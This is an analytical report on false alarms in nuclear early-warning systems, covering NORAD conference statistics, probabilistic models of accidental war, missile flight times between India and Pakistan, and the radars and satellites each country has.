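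If each sensor gives ten false alarms a year and the window is five minutes, the expected number of overlaps per year is 2 × 10 × 10 × 5 ÷ 525,600 (the number of minutes in a year), or about one in 525 years. Most of these overlaps would be easy to dismiss, because the two sensors would disagree about the place, heading or number of missiles. If only one overlap in a hundred matched well enough to pass for a single launch, a convincing double alarm would occur about once in 50,000 years.

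Now suppose that 1 percent of the alarms have a cause that affects both sensors. At ten alarms a year, these shared causes produce one double alarm every ten years, about 50 times as often as chance does. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or event makes several sensors or channels wrong together. In this example, common causes produce more double alarms than chance does unless they account for fewer than about one alarm in 5,000. A common cause can also produce reports that match. The 1979 simulation contained what Forden and colleagues called "all the signals" of a massive first strike.

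Better sensors reduce double false alarms that happen by chance more than those with a shared cause. Halving each sensor's false alarms cuts the chance overlaps to a quarter. If shared causes still account for the same fraction of each sensor's false alarms, the double alarms they produce fall only by half. To reduce those further, designers have to separate whatever the sensors have in common, such as computers, data links and software.

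The size of the shared fraction in practice is hard to estimate. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of such errors before June 1980. In 1979, NORAD and the other command posts held 78 conferences about possible threats, so two or three equipment errors would have added about 3 percent more incidents. On that basis, 1 percent is not an obviously pessimistic guess, although nobody recorded how many of the errors imitated reports from both types of sensor.

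### The American record of false alarms

Published American figures on false warnings cover the late 1970s and early 1980s, and writers often quote them without explaining what was counted. The Center for Defense Information, a research group, said in 1986 that warning systems had generated 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984, an average of 2,598 a year. About 5 percent of these indications needed further analysis.

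Marsh obtained NORAD's own yearly figures up to 1983, which show what lies behind this total.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

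The routine conferences add up to 17,796. The Center's total is 2,988 higher, about what one more year would add, so its "false indications" were almost certainly routine conferences. Duty officers held these to deal with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. An event could be a real missile test, a natural heat source, or a change to a sensor's position or settings that might make it produce odd data. The conferences on possible threats are a separate count, equal to 5 to 6 percent of the routine ones.

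Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. The same caution applies to this figure, which is easily mistaken for a count of false alarms. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats, and four incidents led to threat assessment conferences, so about one conference in a thousand reached that level.

The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors that crews were still calibrating, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for holding a conference, rather than to the system getting worse. Her explanation is plausible, but it means the counts depend partly on administrative rules, so they are a weak basis for estimating how often sensors err.

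Marsh's account of the threat assessment conferences is less convincing. She writes that in all six cases the sensor site's display showed no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater describe two of the six differently. The Mount Hebo radar itself generated the false report in October 1979, and the Soviet missiles in March 1980 were real.

In the October alarm, a report from one type of sensor got as far as William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. The Pentagon's command post telephoned him to say that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Odom later told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

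No comparable figures exist for the Soviet Union. Podvig (2025) writes in *False alarms and incidents* that documentary evidence of Soviet accidents is virtually nonexistent, and he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known, but these sources cannot provide a yearly rate of minor alarms.

### Marsh's model: two alarms at once

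Marsh wanted to know how often the American warning system might lead a president to retaliate against an attack that wasn't happening. She compares two policies. Under what she calls "launch-on-warning", the president may fire after one type of sensor has reported an attack. Under "launch-under-attack", which she describes as American policy at the time, both types must report it. (Other writers call both policies launch on warning.)

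She estimates a rate of one serious false alarm a year from the six threat assessment conferences, although her table covers seven years, so the rate would be slightly lower. If one type of sensor is enough, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year. She calls this a lower bound because an alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president to act on weak evidence.

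If both types of sensor must agree, a false alarm can lead to a launch only if a second one begins while the first is still active. Marsh allows about 30 minutes for an ICBM's flight and at least three minutes to carry out a launch order, so the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of such an overlap is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.005 percent, and the expected wait for one is 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years. Marsh concludes that the United States will "probably never" launch by accident under the two-sensor policy if the rate of false alarms stays the same.

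Some of her choices make the result too pessimistic. She counts two alarms from the same type of sensor as a double alarm. If each type produced half of the alarms, the overlap formula would give one pair of alarms from different types about every 39,000 years. She also assumes a false alarm lasts for a missile's whole flight time, although crews usually resolve alarms much sooner.

Her assumption of independence works in the opposite direction and matters far more. If 1 percent of her yearly alarms had a cause shared by both sensors, a double alarm would occur about once a century. Her data give reason to expect shared causes, since two of the six conferences followed faults in NORAD's equipment, including the failed chip of June 1980. Her figure of 19,467 years is therefore a poor estimate of how rarely accidental war would happen, though it is a reasonable one of how rarely unrelated sensor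 errors would coincide.

The longer wait calculated for submarine missiles is also misleading. Their shorter flight leaves less time for a second false alarm to arrive by chance, so they look safer in the calculation. It also leaves less time to discover that the first alarm is false, but this part of her model omits that effect.

### The crisis model of Wallace, Crissey and Sennott

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, got a much more alarming result by studying a crisis instead of peacetime. They modelled the steps from an alarm to a launch and found almost no time for a decision unless a government adopted launch on warning. They also cited evidence that both superpowers expected to have to adopt it in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's figures, they estimated that a lengthy crisis would then carry about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger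 an attack.

The 50 percent figure applies only if a long crisis has already begun and both governments have adopted launch on warning. The paper does not estimate how often such crises occur, so the figure is not the chance of war in any given year. A leader also might not order an attack, even after a false alarm severe enough to trigger one.

The calculation depends on how long false alarms last. Wallace and colleagues assumed that their durations follow an exponential distribution, and *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) later adopted the same assumption. Under it, if the average alarm takes *y* minutes to resolve, the chance that one is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where e is about 2.718.

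A few minutes of decision time can greatly change the risk. At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, about 21 would arise in a 30-day crisis. Assume they take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the value Barrett and colleagues treat as most likely. If leaders have 20 minutes to decide, only 0.3 percent of these threats would remain unresolved that long, and the chance of at least one doing so during the crisis is about 7 percent. If leaders have ten minutes, about 6 percent would remain unresolved long enough, and the chance rises to 70 percent. An estimate of 50 percent lies between these two results, so modest changes in the assumed times could change it substantially.

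The exponential assumption is doubtful. It implies that an alarm that has lasted ten minutes is no closer to being resolved than one that has just begun. In practice, a radar may by then have had time to find the missile or show that it isn't there. But a fault in a shared computer could last longer than the formula implies. Barrett and colleagues list this assumption among those that most need checking against data.

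Marsh had already criticised a 1984 simulation by Crissey and Sennott on other grounds, for counting missile display conferences as false alarms and for treating retaliation as automatic if an alarm took too long to resolve. The difference in what they counted as a false alarm explains much of the gap between her results and theirs. NORAD's table lists 999 conferences on possible threats but only six threat assessment conferences, so counting the first kind gives more than 160 times as many alarms as counting the second.

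### The fault tree of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler

Barrett and colleagues modeled peace and crisis together in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back through the events and failures needed to produce it. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use such methods to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not yet occurred, though he sees significant challenges in applying them to nuclear deterrence.

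In calm periods, a false alarm leads to war in this model only if it reaches a threat assessment conference and then a missile attack conference, and a leader decides to launch. In a crisis, a report from only one type of sensor can also be enough to lead to war if nobody resolves it in time. The model also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country, but this contributes much less than ordinary false alarms.

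For most inputs, the authors specified a range of values. A computer drew a value from each range and calculated the yearly chance of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, repeating this 10,000 times. The mean was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 0.02 and 7 percent. Assuming that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times lowered the mean to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

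About half of the mean risk therefore came from crises, even though the model contains only about 14 hours of crisis a year on average. That average follows from an assumed crisis probability of most likely 2 percent a year, and at most 6 percent, and an assumed duration of 13 to 30 days. An hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous in the model as an hour of calm. This is partly because the second-sensor requirement is dropped in a crisis, which exposes leaders to the hundreds of lesser alarms that the rule would normally filter out. Leaders are also assumed to be more willing to launch in a crisis.

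Several of the most important inputs were guesses. Nobody has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so there is no record of launches from which to estimate how often a leader would. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues gave every probability from 0 to 1 equal weight, which averages to one launch for every two alarms that reach a leader. For calm periods, they used the single case of 1995, when Russian leaders did not launch, and a standard statistical formula that gives an average launch probability of one in three after one such case. They also gave equal weight to every possible split between apparent ICBM attacks and apparent submarine attacks, which was among the choices that most affected the result.

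The same formula estimates how often a threat assessment conference would lead to a missile attack conference. If none of 30 threat assessment conferences has done so, the average estimate is about 3 percent, and if none of three has, it is 20 percent. A system with a shorter record of false alarms therefore gets a higher estimated chance of escalation per alarm, and the overall risk falls proportionally less than the number of alarms. The higher estimate reflects how little can be learned from three cases, but a reader could wrongly take the model as evidence that reducing false alarms has little value.

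The better-documented inputs also have problems. The rates come from Marsh's table and were already about 30 years old in 2013. NORAD stopped releasing such data in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues applied the American rates to Russia too, for lack of better data, and assumed that Russian procedures were similar. A later fault tree published by RAND relies on the same assumption about procedures. Barrett and colleagues also treat a threat assessment conference as the usual sign that a second sensor has confirmed an attack, which fits the events of 1979 and 1980 poorly.

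Barrett and colleagues compare their median with Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war between the two countries from all causes. The figures are close, but this is only weak support for the median. Hellman's estimate also covers deliberate war, and the two estimates are not independent because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from his work.

History provides only a loose check on estimates of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. No such war occurred in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which by the paper's calculation is enough to reject, at the usual 95 percent level, an average risk above about 8 percent a year. The paper's estimates pass this test, but so would an estimate of one war in 10,000 years.

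## Whether a five-minute missile flight leaves time to confirm

The models of American and Soviet false alarms depend heavily on how many minutes leaders have to resolve an alarm. Leaders in India and Pakistan would have far fewer. In *Early Warning in South Asia*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated how many, and examined what radars and infrared warning satellites could do in that time. They concluded that the sensors might have just enough time to confirm an attack, but leaders would have no time to discuss it.

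### How long the missile takes

Over a few hundred kilometres the curve of the Earth makes little difference, so a short formula gives the coasting time of a missile that flies at the lowest speed that will reach its target:

*T* = (2*R* ÷ *V*) × √(*d* ÷ *R*)

Here *d* is the distance to the target, *R* is the Earth's radius (6,370 km) and *V* is escape velocity (11.18 km per second), the speed an object needs to leave the Earth for good. *T* is then about 14.3 × √*d* seconds, with *d* in kilometres.

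A missile has to fly faster to go farther, so its flight time grows only with the square root of the distance. The path from Pakistan's Sargodha air base to New Delhi is about 7 percent as long as a typical path between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the flight takes roughly a quarter of the time.

A missile fired the 581 km from Sargodha to New Delhi coasts for just under 350 seconds. Mian and colleagues add a minute for the engine burn and another for re-entry, for a total of about eight minutes. The 608 km flight from Agra to Lahore also takes about eight minutes. The longest flight they consider, about 2,000 km from near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram in southern India, takes about 13 minutes. The formula is accurate to about ten seconds on the shortest path and to about 10 percent on the longest.

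An attacker can shorten the flight by firing a longer-range missile at a lower angle. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the missile spends more of its flight in air thick enough to slow it, so the figures here come from a computer simulation. The simulation uses a hypothetical missile that burns for 95 seconds. At its maximum range of 1,082 km, it climbs to 250 km and lands after 556 seconds. Fired only 611 km on a flat path, it climbs to 54 km and lands after 312 seconds.

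The paper does not analyse the heating on this path in detail, but says a thin protective layer on the warhead should deal with it, with a slight loss of accuracy. Its figure of 312 seconds is therefore best read as the shortest flight a defender should plan for at that distance. An ordinary flight takes eight minutes.

### A radar at Ambala

The study places a radar at Ambala, an Indian air base 437 km from Sargodha, and models it on the Green Pine, an Israeli radar that India had recently bought. Much of the Green Pine's performance was secret, so the study estimates the missing figures from better-known American radars. India has since built longer-range radars of its own.

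By their estimate, such a radar could detect the whole body of a missile, seen from the side, at about 2,300 km. Its power is therefore not the limit at first. The horizon is, and the radar also avoids echoes from the ground by not searching below 3 degrees above the horizontal. The lowest height at which it can detect an object at distance *d* is roughly

*h* = *d*² ÷ 2*R* + *d* × tan 3°

At 437 km, the curve of the Earth hides the first 15 km and the 3-degree limit another 23 km, so a missile rising straight up from Sargodha would stay hidden until it reached 38 km. A real missile tilts towards its target and comes closer to the radar as it climbs, so in the simulation the radar first detects it at a height of 30.5 km, 87 seconds after launch.

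A first detection doesn't show where the missile is going, and Pakistan often tests missiles, so the authors allow 20 seconds of tracking to establish that the target is in India. The earliest usable warning therefore comes about 110 seconds after launch, which is about 200 seconds before impact.

The 20 seconds is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it may be optimistic. The missile's engine is still burning for the first eight, so its path can still change. Once the warhead separates, the radar has a much smaller target. The study puts the radar's range against a warhead seen nose-on at only 229 km, and the missile would still be more than 300 km away, so the radar might have to follow the empty missile body instead. The calculation also puts Ambala directly under the missile's path, and detection could come later if the radar were off to one side, according to the study.

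### What a satellite would add

An infrared satellite can reliably detect a missile once it climbs above the clouds, which the study puts at 10 to 12 km. The missile reaches that height half a minute to a minute after launch. The radar at Ambala detects it about a minute and a half after launch, so a satellite would give half a minute to a minute more warning. For a missile fired between the United States and Russia, a satellite gives many minutes more warning than radar.

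*When early warning is no warning*, a newspaper article by Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004), says that a satellite would give warning "no earlier than a radar". Their earlier study doesn't quite support this, since it gives the satellite a lead of half a minute, which is a noticeable part of 200 seconds. But only a government willing to act on the satellite alone would gain that time, because one that waits for both sensors has no confirmed warning until the radar finishes tracking, at about 110 seconds.

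The satellite would thus be useful for checking the radar, and the check would add almost no delay. An Indian prime minister would have both reports within about a minute of each other, whereas an American president who waits for the second sensor loses ten minutes or more.

### The American timetable

The United States would have about half an hour in an attack by Russian ICBMs. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out what would happen in that time. The table compares Blair's timetable with the flight of the study's low-flying missile, in minutes after launch.

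| Step | Russian ICBM fired at the United States | Low-flying missile fired from Sargodha at New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 0.5 to 1, if India had such a satellite |
| Radar detects the missile | 10 to 15 | 1.5 |
| First judgement of whether the threat is real | 4 | just under 2 |
| Head of government told | 4 to 9 | after 2 |
| Latest time for a decision | 17 | before 5 |
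| Impact | 27 to 30 | 5 |

If India followed the American timetable, the missile might land on New Delhi while aides were still trying to reach the country's leader. American crews get about three minutes just to judge whether a satellite report is real, and India would have little more than that for everything after the radar's warning.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair's timetable leaves up to seven minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Mian and colleagues, using Blair's earlier work, estimate about ten minutes for an American president but only three for Russian leaders. These minutes may come before the second sensor has reported. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, notes that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before the radars could report.

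Launching missiles also takes time. According to a 1975 RAND report described by the National Security Archive (2019), American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If Indian or Pakistani missiles took as long, none could escape a base before a low-flying missile hit it, even if the order went out the moment the attacker launched. Missiles at other bases would survive the first impact without launching early. A fast response therefore makes most sense against an attack on the leaders themselves, the case the study examines, because they might not live to give an order later.

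### Whether the response has to be automatic

Mian and colleagues conclude that any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic". It would have to be predetermined because a government can't work out a policy in 200 seconds. Whether it would have to be automatic depends on the policy. The study describes two. A government could launch on warning, or it could ride out the attack and decide afterwards, in which case nothing has to happen automatically. Under either policy, it could also pass the warning to missile defences. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, points out that an American president "always has the option not to employ nuclear weapons".

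An accident on 9 March 2022 provides a partial test. During maintenance, India mistakenly launched a missile that crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) identifies it as very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. Pakistan's radars tracked it for 6 minutes and 46 seconds. It was over Pakistani territory for the last 3 minutes and 44 seconds, according to Dawn's *Indian missile flew over 100km inside Pakistan*, which gave the officers watching it about as much time as the study's 200 seconds.

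Pakistan did not shoot the missile down or retaliate. Officials explained that the rules in peacetime differ from those in war. Pakistan had thus decided in advance how to respond, as the study predicts, but the decision was to hold fire. Afterwards, the air force grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases on high alert for days. The incident is weak evidence of how Pakistan would act in a crisis, because it involved a single unarmed missile on a quiet evening.

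The radar track also seems to have put the missile's origin in the wrong place. Pakistan said it first detected the missile near Sirsa, while India said the launch took place near Ambala, about 175 km away. The Federation of American Scientists finds the Indian account more likely because there is a BrahMos base near Ambala. At the speed Pakistan reported, the missile would have needed more than three minutes to cover that distance. Pakistani officers at first thought it was heading for a firing range inside India. Six minutes of data from one type of sensor correctly showed a missile but left its origin and target uncertain.

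The fighting of May 2025 raised the separate problem of identifying a missile's warhead. India fired a BrahMos at Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* reports that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile was nuclear-armed. As a politician, he has reasons to stress the danger, and there is no public evidence that the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead. But if his account is right, officers already knew the missile was real, and a second sensor would not have told them what it carried.

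During the same fighting, India reportedly used a warning for missile defence, as the study suggests. According to The Tribune's *Delhi-bound Fatah-II missile shot down over Sirsa*, Indian radars detected a Pakistani ballistic missile heading for the Delhi region and an air-defence unit shot it down. The EurAsian Times' *Lightning Struck Pakistan's Ballistic Missile* reports that the type of missile could not be verified and suggests the target may have been an air base at Sirsa. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) warns that false information still obscures much of what happened, so this case shows little about how well the radars performed.

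The best record of automatic responses comes from the 1991 Gulf War, which American Patriot air-defence batteries in Saudi Arabia began in a mode where computers controlled firing. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, stray signals from friendly aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars leaked into the backs of the Patriot radars, and the software misidentified them as missiles. The batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at 20 false targets. Engineers fixed the software and shielded the radars, and the units switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

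The first of these false targets appeared on 18 January, two days before Iraq's first real missile attack in that area. The wider American warning system, which relied mainly on infrared satellites, had reported no launch. If the batteries had needed a satellite report first, they would not have fired.

The Department of Defense counts at least 60 other false alarms during the war and attributes most of them to hasty readings of satellite infrared data. Bombs and burning weapons stores were plausible sources of the infrared signals. Crews cancelled many of these alarms within minutes. That was acceptable for alerts that sent people into shelters and chemical suits, but a nuclear launch order would have left no time for a correction.

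### Whether a second sensor creates false confidence

Mian and colleagues accept that a satellite independent of the radar could reduce false alarms, but they warn that a second sensor makes the system more complex and can lead decision-makers to trust it too much. A common-cause failure is still possible because staff have to analyse the two reports together.

The study's example is the Thule radar in Greenland. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling above it so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could tell whether somebody had attacked it. In January 1968 the B-52 on patrol crashed. The study argues that if it had hit the radar, NORAD would have lost the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it at the same moment, and might have taken this as two signs of a Soviet attack.

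A short flight makes this kind of error harder to catch. According to the study, American officers took eight minutes to dismiss one warning in 1980. A missile on an ordinary flight from Sargodha would reach New Delhi in the same time. Two matching reports would arrive almost together, leaving no time to check whether they had a common cause.

The warning applies less when a working second sensor has a clear view and detects nothing, because officers can then hold back at once without an inquiry. In a five-minute flight, a second sensor is probably more useful for stopping a response than for justifying one. A single satellite would be unreliable even for stopping a response. The study cites reports that solar glare often blinded American satellites for hours at a time, so India would need at least two, far enough apart that the sun seldom blinded both.

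More fundamentally, the authors worry that military organisations with a warning system will want to launch on warning, so they proposed that both countries do without early warning. They argue this more than they demonstrate it, but it has an American precedent. In a 1968 history described by the National Security Archive, Strategic Air Command suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to submarine missiles that could hit the ICBM bases with little notice. The Archive's documents also record objections from inside the government.

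### What has changed since 2003

Later missiles have not changed the flight times much. In *Night of Murder*, Lewis estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and India's short-range Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. He thinks a warning is extremely unlikely to reach either prime minister before the missile lands. The study's estimate is less pessimistic, leaving about three minutes even on the flat path, but it assumes that every step before the warning goes perfectly.

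The study's other simplifications fit today's missiles less well. It considers one ballistic missile flying from a known base towards a radar that searches a 120-degree sector. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, a more recent essay, points to Pakistan's Ababeel, which is meant to carry several warheads, and to sea-launched Babur cruise missiles, which could come from directions a radar like the one at Ambala doesn't cover. A supersonic cruise missile takes longer than a ballistic one to cover the same distance, but it stays below a radar's horizon for more of the flight.

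India has also begun to store some missiles in sealed tubes, which allows it to keep the warhead attached. The Federation of American Scientists reports claims by former Indian officials that some weapons could be ready within seconds or minutes. Such readiness would make it easier to launch on warning, which the study treats as a future danger.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, the newer American satellites are three times as sensitive as the DSP satellites on which the study relied, and scan the same area twice as often. Lockheed Martin's *SBIRS Fact Sheet* lists a "see-to-ground" sensor, which might detect a launch before the missile has climbed through the lower atmosphere, at least in clear weather. But even a satellite that detected the ignition would be only 87 seconds ahead of the radar at Ambala.

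### Korea and the Gulf

The same formula, with two minutes added for burn and re-entry, gives rough flight times elsewhere. The last column applies the study's 3-degree limit to a radar placed at the target.

| Route | Distance | Ordinary flight time | Radar could first detect the missile after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul and Pyongyang | 195 km | 5 min | just over 1 min |
| Kuwait City and Bushehr, on Iran's coast | 280 km | 6 min | just over 1 min |
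| Tokyo and Pyongyang | 1,290 km | 10–11 min | about 2 min |
| Tel Aviv and Tehran | 1,590 km | 11–12 min | about 2.5 min |

On the two short routes, a satellite would report less than a minute before the radar, as in South Asia. On the two long routes, it would report one to two minutes before the radar, and probably earlier in practice. The study's radar could detect a separated warhead at 725 km at most, so on the long routes it would have to detect either the larger missile body or the warhead once it had come much closer.

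North Korea's leaders would have the least time if an attack came from just across the border. An ordinary flight over that distance takes about as long as the study's flat-path flight to New Delhi. Iran would have longer against a missile from Israel, perhaps nine minutes after a powerful, well-placed radar detected it. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so a false alarm there could set off conventional missiles or air defences, but not a nuclear strike.

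## The warning sensors of India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have no known infrared warning satellites. India would rely on a few large radars acquired for missile defence, and Pakistan on radars meant mainly for tracking aircraft. Neither country can therefore confirm an attack by dual phenomenology, whatever direction it comes from. India might gain that ability if its government or one of two private firms puts suitable satellites into orbit.

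### India's radars

India has four long-range tracking radars, according to *Air Defence Mechanisms*, a 2025 study by Tripathi and Bommakanti for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi. Two are Green Pines, which Israel supplied in the early 2000s, and two are Swordfish, a version India built under licence. All four send data to a Mission Control Centre, which also receives data from radar aircraft and the EL/M-2090 Terra, another Israeli radar system that searches at very long range.

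Published ranges for the tracking radars vary widely. Tripathi and Bommakanti give 600 km, "reportedly extended" to 1,500. Kumbar (2025), in *IADWS*, an article for the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, gives the Swordfish a detection range of 600 to 800 km but also says it can track a small object at 1,000 km. These figures are comparable only if they refer to the same target. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar would have to be about 39 times as sensitive to detect the same object at 1,500 km as at 600. In the 2003 study of a radar at Ambala, a Green Pine's estimated range against a separated warhead was only a tenth of its range against a whole missile.

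The longer range is useful mainly against China. Under that study's assumptions about the horizon, an object 1,500 km away must be about 255 km up for the radar to detect it. The study's hypothetical missile, fired to its full range of 1,082 km, never climbs that high. A missile fired from deep inside China would climb well above that height. Against Pakistan, the extra sensitivity would still help a radar follow a small warhead after it separates from the missile.

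India's missile-defence plans suggest which directions these radars cover. Phase I, completed in 2019, is designed to counter Pakistani missiles with ranges of up to 2,000 km, and Phase II, still under way, is for Chinese missiles with ranges of up to 5,000 km. Tripathi and Bommakanti write that the interceptors protect cities such as Delhi and Mumbai, along with nuclear and space sites, and Kumbar lists the lack of cover elsewhere as a gap. Radar coverage is therefore probably best towards Pakistan, weaker towards China and thin over the sea, although neither source gives the radars' positions and bearings. The 2003 study assumed that a Green Pine searches a 120-degree sector, so four of them don't necessarily provide all-round cover.

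In December 2024, Indian newspapers reported talks with Russia about buying a Voronezh, a large radar that Russia uses in its own warning network. The radar could give India earlier warning of missiles from China or the Indian Ocean, but it would not be a second type of sensor.

Radar aircraft help most against cruise missiles. From a height of 9 km, an aircraft has a line of sight to a missile flying at 100 metres up to about 370 km away, roughly ten times as far as a radar on the ground. India has three large Phalcon aircraft, which cover all directions to more than 400 km, and a few smaller Netras, which cover 240 degrees to about 200 km. *India's missing eyes in the sky* (Mishra, 2026) quotes Ravi Kapoor, a retired air marshal, as saying that in practice only four aircraft are available at any time. Kapoor thinks India needs at least 20 to cover nearly 7,000 km of borders and about 11,000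 km of coast. A press report reproduced by DRDO (2026), the government's defence research organisation, says the defence ministry has cleared the way for 12 more.

India's air force combines most of its radar data in a command system with nine centres, and the army has its own system, called Akashteer. By January 2025, the two services had connected these systems at one site. Kapoor says that Indian aircraft and ground stations still lack a common secure data link because their radios use different signal formats. This slows the comparison of sensor data, but separate links also make it less likely that one fault will corrupt all the data.

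### Imaging satellites and warning satellites

An imaging satellite photographs places of interest, sometimes in infrared, but unlike a warning satellite it doesn't watch constantly for launches. *Space-Nuclear Nexus* (Jalil, 2025), a paper from the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad, reports that India has at least ten imaging satellites in military use.

EOS-05, which India launched on 4 September 2026, is an imaging satellite that is easy to mistake for a warning satellite because it is designed for a similar orbit. The Week's *ISRO successfully launches GSLV-F17 carrying EOS-05 satellite* (2026) calls it the country's first imaging satellite meant to operate about 36,000 km up. The Space Review's *ISRO's comeback with the successful launch of EOS-05* (2026) lists its purposes as disaster monitoring, weather, farming and forestry.

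The EOS-05 satellite takes pictures much too slowly to warn of a launch. According to Outrocket's *EOS-05* (2026), a page on a launch-tracking site, it can photograph the whole subcontinent about every 30 minutes and selected areas every five. The American DSP satellites scan the Earth every ten seconds. The hypothetical missile in the 2003 study burns for 95 seconds and is above the clouds for only the last 35 to 65 seconds of the burn. One picture every five minutes would have a 12 to 22 percent chance of catching the visible part of the burn, and one every 30 minutes would have a 2 to 4 percent chance. Even a picture that caught it would show only a bright spot, and there would be no second picture seconds later to show whether the spot was moving.

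India's main military space programme, SBS-III, also consists of imaging satellites. The Mirror Asia's *India fast-tracks border surveillance satellites* (2025) reports that the cabinet committee approved $3.2 billion for it in October 2024. The space agency, ISRO, is to build 21 satellites and private firms another 31. GBP's *India's 2026 Space Strategy* (2026) reports that they are to carry radar and optical cameras. It also says that the government sped up the programme after finding blind spots in 2025. Arthur's *India plans to spend $3 billion on space* (2024) reports a senior general's view that the military could not keep relying on foreign satellites.

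These satellites could photograph mobile launchers leaving their garrisons, which might warn of an attack hours before it began. They couldn't reliably detect the launch itself. Neither their radar images, which are made from echoes off the ground, nor their optical images would supply the missing infrared detection. Officials expected the first to launch in 2026, but The Space Review reports only one Indian orbital launch before July of that year.

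### Digantara and SatLeo Labs

Two Indian companies propose to detect missile launches from space. One of them, Digantara, in Bangalore, began by tracking satellites and debris. Press Release Watch (2025), a blog, describes Digantara's plan for a missile-warning system called Albatross, with satellite launches scheduled for 2026 and 2027 and India and the United States as intended customers. The system would combine data from satellites and ground sensors.

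The company raised $50 million in December 2025. Its chief executive, Anirudh Sharma, said $25–30 million of this would go to equipment in space (Nishanth P, 2026, *India's Digantara advances space-based surveillance, missile-tracking capabilities*). That is less than 1 percent of the SBS-III budget. It might pay for small satellites to demonstrate the method, but probably not for a network reliable enough for nuclear warning. In a later interview with The Week, Sharma said the company was still working towards infrared detection of launches.

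SatLeo Labs, founded in Ahmedabad in 2023, makes thermal cameras for satellites. Kadidal reports in *Indian firm develops satellite-based thermal sensing for missile detection* that the company plans 15 satellites with cameras for two infrared bands and visible light. Its chief executive, Shravan Bhati, says the satellites could trace a missile to its launch point in near real time. Werner (2025) reports in *SatLeo prepares to launch first thermal-imaging payload* that the company had earlier aimed to launch the first of 12 small satellites by the end of 2026. *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space* (Kuthunur, 2026), published that November, presents the satellites as a way to detect city heat, stressed crops and wildfires.

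A satellite good at these civilian tasks may not be good at missile warning. To measure ground temperature, it has to use infrared wavelengths that pass through the air, so it lacks the DSP satellites' protection against reflected sunlight. Bhati argues that anything hotter than 1,000°C stands out clearly, but that includes gas flares and burning ammunition stores as well as rocket plumes.

Fifteen satellites would also leave gaps if they flew low, as small imaging satellites usually do. A satellite 500 km up has a line of sight to less than 4 percent of the Earth's surface, so fifteen could cover at most about 55 percent at once. Actual coverage would probably be much smaller, because most cameras don't view the whole area out to the horizon. A Pakistani missile could complete its flight while no satellite was in position to detect it.

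### Pakistan's sensors

Pakistan has concentrated on defending its bases from air attack and relies largely on fighter aircraft to defend the rest of its territory. The army's Chinese anti-aircraft missiles range from the FM-90, which reaches about 15 km, to the long-range HQ-9/P. The army connects them in a single network, but Tripathi and Bommakanti say it is unclear whether this network is fully integrated with the air force's.

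Air-defence radars can track a ballistic missile during part of its flight, but they are poorly suited to early warning. On an ordinary 600 km flight, a missile peaks at about 150 km, far above where aircraft fly and these radars normally search. On the way down, it travels at more than 2 km per second, so a radar that first detected it 100 km away would give less than a minute's warning.

Pakistan has more radar aircraft than India. Mishra counts about ten, six of them Swedish Saab 2000s and four Chinese ZDK-03s. They extend coverage against aircraft and low-flying missiles, but Mishra does not describe them as a warning system for ballistic missiles.

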